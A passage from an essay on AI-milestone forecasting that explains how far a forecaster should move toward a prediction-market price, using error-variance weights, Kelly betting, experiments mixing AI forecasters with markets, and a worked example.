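A forecaster can also check their consistency by imagining that the panel had agreed with them. If they would have cited LEAP as support, they can't fairly reject it for the panel's lack of forecasting practice when its median is 2050 instead.

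## How far should the forecaster move?

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 40% chance and finds a market at 20% can stay put, adopt the market's number or settle somewhere in between. If w is the own weight, the share of the final forecast that rests on the forecaster's own number, then

final forecast = w × independent forecast + (1 − w) × market forecast.

The forecasts can be probabilities or log odds. With w = 1 the forecaster ignores the market, and with w = 0 they copy it.

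### Comparing the errors

Suppose the available evidence supports one right number, and the forecaster and the market each miss it by a random amount that averages zero. If V is the variance of each one's error and the errors are independent, the variance of the final forecast's error is

w² × V(own) + (1 − w)² × V(market).

This is smallest when

w = V(market) ÷ (V(own) + V(market)).

If the forecaster typically misses by 0.8 in log odds and the market by 0.6, the variances are 0.64 and 0.36, so w, the weight on the forecaster's own number, is 0.36. The final forecast typically misses by 0.48, less than either alone. A forecaster should therefore keep some weight on their own number even if the market is more accurate, and move a little toward the market even if it is less accurate.

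Errors about AI are rarely independent, because traders and forecasters read the same reports. If C is the covariance of the errors, the best weight becomes

w = (V(market) − C) ÷ (V(own) + V(market) − 2C).

If the forecaster's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the market's, the forecaster's weight in the example falls from 0.36 to 0.23. At a correlation of 0.75 it falls to zero, because the forecaster's estimate then contains the market's error plus some additional error. If the forecaster were more accurate than the market, shared errors would raise the forecaster's weight.

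Nobody knows these variances for AI milestones, but a moderately wrong weight does little harm. Using 0.5 in the first example instead of 0.36 raises the error variance from 0.23 to 0.25, while ignoring the market raises it to 0.64. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests AI forecasters against market prices, also notes that simple averages can hold up well when the weights are wrong. It suggests that a more refined mix would vary the weights with the time left and the market's uncertainty.

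Amounts of evidence can be easier to think about than variances. If the forecaster's belief rests on t independent observations and the market's on t′, the weight on the forecaster's own belief is t ÷ (t + t′). The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* turns this into rules of thumb. A forecaster who knows as much as the market, but different things, gets a weight of 1/2, and one whose extra knowledge is half as important as the market's gets 1/3.

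### What the size of a bet implies

Gamblers use the same weight, often without realising it. The Kelly bet is the share of a betting fund to stake if you want the fund to grow as fast as possible in the long run. For someone who believes the probability is p and can buy "Yes" at a price of m, it is

(p − m) ÷ (1 − m).

At 40% against a price of 20 cents, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter of the fund. Many gamblers find this frightening and stake only a fraction of the Kelly bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that staking a fraction w of it is the same as making a full Kelly bet on a belief closer to the price:

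w × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m) = (p′ − m) ÷ (1 − m), where p′ = w × p + (1 − w) × m.

The two sides are equal because w × (p − m) = w × p + (1 − w) × m − m. In the example, a third of the Kelly bet is 8.3% of the fund, the same as the full Kelly bet for someone who put the probability at 26.7%.

In *Kelly Bet or Update?*, Abram Demski concludes that people who bet a quarter of the Kelly amount are acting as if they gave their own view a weight of only 25%. He thinks they should bet more, admit that their probability isn't what they said it was, or explain why they are more averse to risk than the Kelly formula assumes.

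There are good explanations for betting less than the Kelly formula recommends on AI milestones. The formula assumes that bets win or lose independently, as one of Demski's commenters points out, but a slowdown in AI would make all of someone's bets on fast progress lose together. The same commenter notes that many small bets are better when money is limited and bets take a long time to pay out. A full Kelly bet from a large fund would also move the price in a thin market before the trader had finished buying.

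Suppose someone who says 40% stakes only 1% of their fund at 20 cents. Taken literally, the bet implies that they give their own forecast a weight of 0.04 and believe the probability is 20.8%. More likely, they dislike risk. To check, they can ask themselves what number they would enter in a forecasting contest with no money at stake. If the answer is still 40%, the small bet reflects caution about money. If it is 25%, they have already moved most of the way to the market and should say so.

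Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports-prediction contest in which the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants. That is a strong argument for moving towards a crowd's forecast, although sports fans get far more feedback on their predictions than AI forecasters do.

### When averaging gives the wrong answer

Averaging fails when each side has evidence the other lacks, as in a puzzle from the forum post *A semi-technical question about prediction markets and private info*.

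Suppose a die is biased towards one face, but nobody knows which. That face comes up half the time, and each of the others comes up one time in ten. You roll the die once in private and get a 6, which is five times as likely if the die is biased towards 6 as if it is biased towards any other face. You then find a prediction market that puts the probability of a bias towards 3 at 50%, and of a bias towards each other face at 10%.

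| Die favours | Market's odds | Factor from your roll | Product | Probability from multiplying | Probability from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 36% | 30% |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 36% | 30% |
| Each other face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7% | 10% |

Averaging leaves the other four faces at 10% each, although both the market and your roll are evidence against them. Averaging is further off when the two sides agree. If the market had also given 50% to a bias towards 6, multiplying would give 25 ÷ 30, or 83%, while any average would stay at 50%. Each side's probability is correct given its evidence, so there are no errors for averaging to cancel.

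Multiplying is right only if everyone started by treating the six faces as equally likely, the traders drew the right conclusion from their rolls, and your roll wasn't one of them. If a trader watched you roll and bet accordingly, the price already reflects your 6, and you should use that price as your forecast.

For a yes-or-no question, multiplying the evidence is the same as extremizing away from the base rate with a factor of 2. If an independent forecast is 40% and the market is at 20%, the result is 60% with a base rate of 10%, and 28% with a base rate of 30%. An AI forecaster can rarely multiply the evidence this way, because most of the evidence behind both its forecast and the market price is public.

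A forecaster can sometimes isolate the one thing that traders don't know. Suppose the forecaster has seen an unpublished test result that is twice as likely if the milestone will arrive on time as if it won't. If they otherwise trust a market at 20%, they can double its odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives a probability of 33%.

### An experiment with an AI forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, directly estimated how much weight to give the forecaster's own forecast, using an AI system as the forecaster. In the system, ten agents search the news separately, a supervising agent investigates where they disagree, and a final step moves the resulting probability further from 50%.

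Alur and colleagues ran two tests. The one they consider harder used 322 liquid markets on politics, economics, and AI and other technology that settled between April 2 and May 23, 2025. The system forecast each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The other test used 76 questions that ForecastBench had taken from public prediction markets. In each test, they looked for the weight between 0 and 1 that gave the mix of the system's and the market's forecasts the lowest Brier score.

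| Test | System's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Brier score of the mix | Own weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 forecasts on liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.47 |
| 76 ForecastBench questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 | 0.42 to 1.00 |

On the liquid markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but mixing the two was more accurate than the price alone, as the variance formula predicts. On the ForecastBench questions, the mix did slightly worse than the system alone, so including the price didn't help. The intervals for the two weights overlap slightly, so the true weights may be closer together than the estimates of 0.33 and 0.87.

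The higher weight, 0.87, also seems to be a poor guide to how far an independent forecast should move. Alur and colleagues report elsewhere that the system scored 0.085 on these 76 questions without the market price and 0.075 when they showed it the price. The mixing test lists the system's score as 0.075, so the system had apparently already taken the price into account. If so, it's no surprise that adding the price again didn't help.

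The test behind the lower weight has problems too. The five forecasts on each market share one outcome, so its 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 outcomes. Alur and colleagues also ran the test after the events, so a search could return a page that revealed the answer. They estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results, and assuming the worst about the affected ForecastBench questions made the Brier score only 0.6% worse.

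Other researchers have found much more leakage. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four search services returned while questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches after the questions had settled. Even with filters meant to exclude later pages, the repeated searches effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Any leakage makes the AI look better than it was, so the right weight on its own forecast in liquid markets could be below 0.33.

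Neither weight transfers directly to an AI milestone several years away. Alur and colleagues made their forecasts no more than about three months before each market closed, when forecasting is mostly a matter of searching the news thoroughly. A milestone in 2030 depends more on which model of AI progress is right. The AGI contracts are also less liquid than the markets in the test, which probably makes their prices less accurate and would justify giving the forecaster's own estimate more weight. But the forecaster's errors also grow over long periods, and the weight depends on the ratio of those errors to the market's.

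### Have later experiments agreed?

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. They took 4,974 settled questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and asked four language models for probabilities without web search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the outside forecasts' score. Mixing the models' probabilities into the outside forecasts still improved those forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% interval of 1.80% to 4.90%. On a later set of 1,173 questions the gain was similar, but the interval included zero.

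They also found that the models deserved more weight where fewer people had taken part. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. Mixing in the models' forecasts clearly helped on Manifold but barely helped on Polymarket. This fits the argument for trusting thin markets less, although even the thinnest kept about 80% of the weight. A person with a detailed timeline might deserve more than 0.20, since these models couldn't look anything up.

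Tao and colleagues found no gain from mixing model forecasts with the market price. They used 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, most of them about sport, and gave the models only search results saved before the outcome. The market's Brier score was 0.176, and even a mix that favoured the market did worse. When they let one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, see the price and trade on it, the model moved its forecast about halfway to the price. This improved its Brier score by 0.018, but it was still 0.010 worse than the market, so it should have moved further.

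The best weight also depends on the quality of the competing forecast. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared 16 weekly markets on influenza hospitalisations with a combined forecast from specialist disease models. The best mix of the two put no weight on the market. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, however, Crosier (2026) found that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the best single public forecast in six of seven American cities. The influenza sample is small and covers only one season, but together the two results show that it isn't safe to assume that markets beat models, even on short-term questions with plenty of data.

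How far to move also depends on how much the forecaster already knows. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) describes two statistical models that predict company earnings, one much more sophisticated than the other. Adding share-price data cut the simpler model's error by 0.60% and the sophisticated model's by only 0.14%. By the same logic, someone who has spent a month on a timeline should expect to learn less from a market price than someone who has spent an hour.

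### One revision from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. Lena is forecasting whether an AI model will complete 80% of a secret set of freelance software jobs by the end of 2028, two years from now. Before looking at any market or poll, she writes down 45%, the date and her reasons. If she saw a price first, she would find it hard to tell what she would have said without it.

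Lena then finds a contract on the milestone that pays only if an independent tester publishes the result by the deadline. She estimates a 7% chance that a model reaches 80% but nobody publishes in time, and a 2% chance that a faulty test settles the contract as "Yes". Her independent forecast for the contract is therefore 45% − 7% + 2%, or 40%.

The site displays 25%, the price of the last trade, three weeks ago. The best offers are now to buy at 19 cents and sell at 23, so the midpoint is 21%. Because the venue pays interest on stakes, locking up money for two years has little effect on what traders will pay, and that price is compatible only with beliefs from about 19% to 21%. She uses 20%. She also notes that $700 could push the price up to 40%, which affects how much she trusts it.

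Next she looks for anything the traders know that she doesn't. This step can matter more than the choice of weight. In an example from Tao and colleagues, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for a new album, while traders gave a 99% chance to more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. When traders are that confident and that far from the public projections, it's a sign that they are watching data the forecaster hasn't found.

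Lena reads the comments under the contract and checks what was in the news when the price last moved. Several traders argue that the testers will replace the easiest jobs with harder ones in 2027. She had already allowed for that, so her forecast stays at 40%. If the argument had been new to her, she should have lowered her forecast first and then given the price less weight than planned, because her forecast would already have included part of what the traders knew.

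She can't name any private evidence, so averaging is more suitable than multiplying. Her 40% is −0.405 in log odds and the market's 20% is −1.386. With an own weight of 1/3, the result is

(1/3) × (−0.405) + (2/3) × (−1.386) = −1.059,

which is a probability of 26%.

| Own weight | Reason for choosing it | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full deference to the market | 20% |
| 1/3 | Alur and colleagues' result for liquid markets | 26% |
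| 1/2 | Forecaster and market seem equally reliable | 29% |
| 0.87 | Alur and colleagues' result for ForecastBench questions | 37% |
| 1 | No deference | 40% |

The two experimental weights give answers 11 points apart, more than half the original disagreement. Lena has little reason to use 0.87, since it probably comes from forecasts that had already taken the price into account. A weight of 1/3 on her own forecast seems low when $700 could move the market so far. She has no track record to justify trusting herself more than the traders, so she chooses 1/2 and gets 29%.

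Averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities makes little difference here. With a weight of 1/3, it gives 26% instead of 27%. The choice would matter more if the market had been at 1%, because averaging the log odds would then give 4%, while averaging the probabilities would give 14%.

If Lena has forecast a whole timeline, she has to change the rest of it too. One simple method is to shrink all her probabilities for dates before 2029 by the same factor, so that they add up to 29% instead of 40%, and scale up the later ones to add up to 71%. Her new median is then the date by which her original curve had reached 58%. This assumes that the traders disagree with her only about whether the milestone arrives before 2029. If they expect slower progress in general, her median should move later still.

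### Keeping both numbers

Lena should publish the 40% as well as the 29%, so that nobody counts the market twice. A reader who saw only the 29% and averaged it equally with the market's 20% would get 24%, which gives Lena's own evidence only a quarter of the weight. Publishing both numbers lets readers start from the 40% and choose a different weight.

Some evidence suggests that a forecast is more useful to others when the forecaster hasn't seen an outside forecast. When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models the outside forecast first, the models' contribution to the combined forecast fell by about half. But *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) asked a model to revise the market's probability that a company would mention certain words on an earnings call, and combining the revised number with the market price beat the price alone. A forecaster can have both benefits by recording an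 independent forecast first and revising it after seeing the outside one.

Lena also needs the independent forecasts to check whether her weight is right. She can do this with an estimate that follows from Tiwari and colleagues' analysis. For each settled question, she subtracts the price from both her forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), then multiplies the two results. She adds up these products and divides the total by the sum of the squared differences between her forecasts and the prices. This gives the weight on her own forecasts that would have produced the best Brier score.

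| Question | Lena | Price | Outcome | Difference × market's miss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.04 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 0.04 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 0 | (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.06 | 0.04 |
| D | 60% | 80% | 1 | (−0.2) × 0.2 = −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Her estimated weight is 0.08 ÷ 0.16, or 0.5. But if question A had gone the other way, the estimate would have been −0.75, which would mean moving away from her own opinion, so four questions are far too few. If she and the market typically differ by 20 points, she needs roughly 125 independent questions to reduce the standard error to 0.2, and 500 to reduce it to 0.1. If they differ by 10 points, she needs four times as many.

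Very few forecasters will ever have 500 settled questions about AI, so Lena should combine her AI record with her record on all questions. Tiwari and colleagues did this by averaging two estimates of the weight a forecaster should put on her own forecast, one from questions of a single kind and one from all questions. With n settled questions of that kind, the first estimate got a share of n ÷ (n + 50) and the second got the rest. Suppose the estimated weight is 0.8 from Lena's 20 AI questions and 0.3 from her whole record. The AI estimate gets a share of 20/70, so on AI questions she should give her own forecast a weight of about 0.44.

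Beygelzimer and colleagues propose a method that works from the first question. Lena starts by giving her own forecast and the market's equal weight. After each result, she adjusts the weights as in the example of Dina and Erik, according to the probability each forecast gave to what happened. If her forecast was 40% and the market's was 20%, her weight rises from 50% to 67% if the event happens and falls to 43% if it doesn't. If she uses these weights to average the probabilities, the ln 2 limit on the loss from averaging two forecasts applies to her total log score over any number of questions. Over time, though, the method usually puts nearly all the weight on one side, even when a mix would have been more accurate.

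These methods need outcomes, and a weight learned on six-month questions may be wrong for a milestone in 2035. For distant milestones, Lena can at least record how far her forecast and the market price each move towards the other. Crosier found that from one update to the next, the official American forecast moved four times as far towards Kalshi's price as the price moved towards the forecast, which suggests that the traders usually had the information first. If Lena's forecasts keep moving towards the price and the price hardly ever moves towards hers, she is probably giving her own forecasts too much weight. This comparison only works with her independent forecasts, because her final forecasts move towards the price by design.
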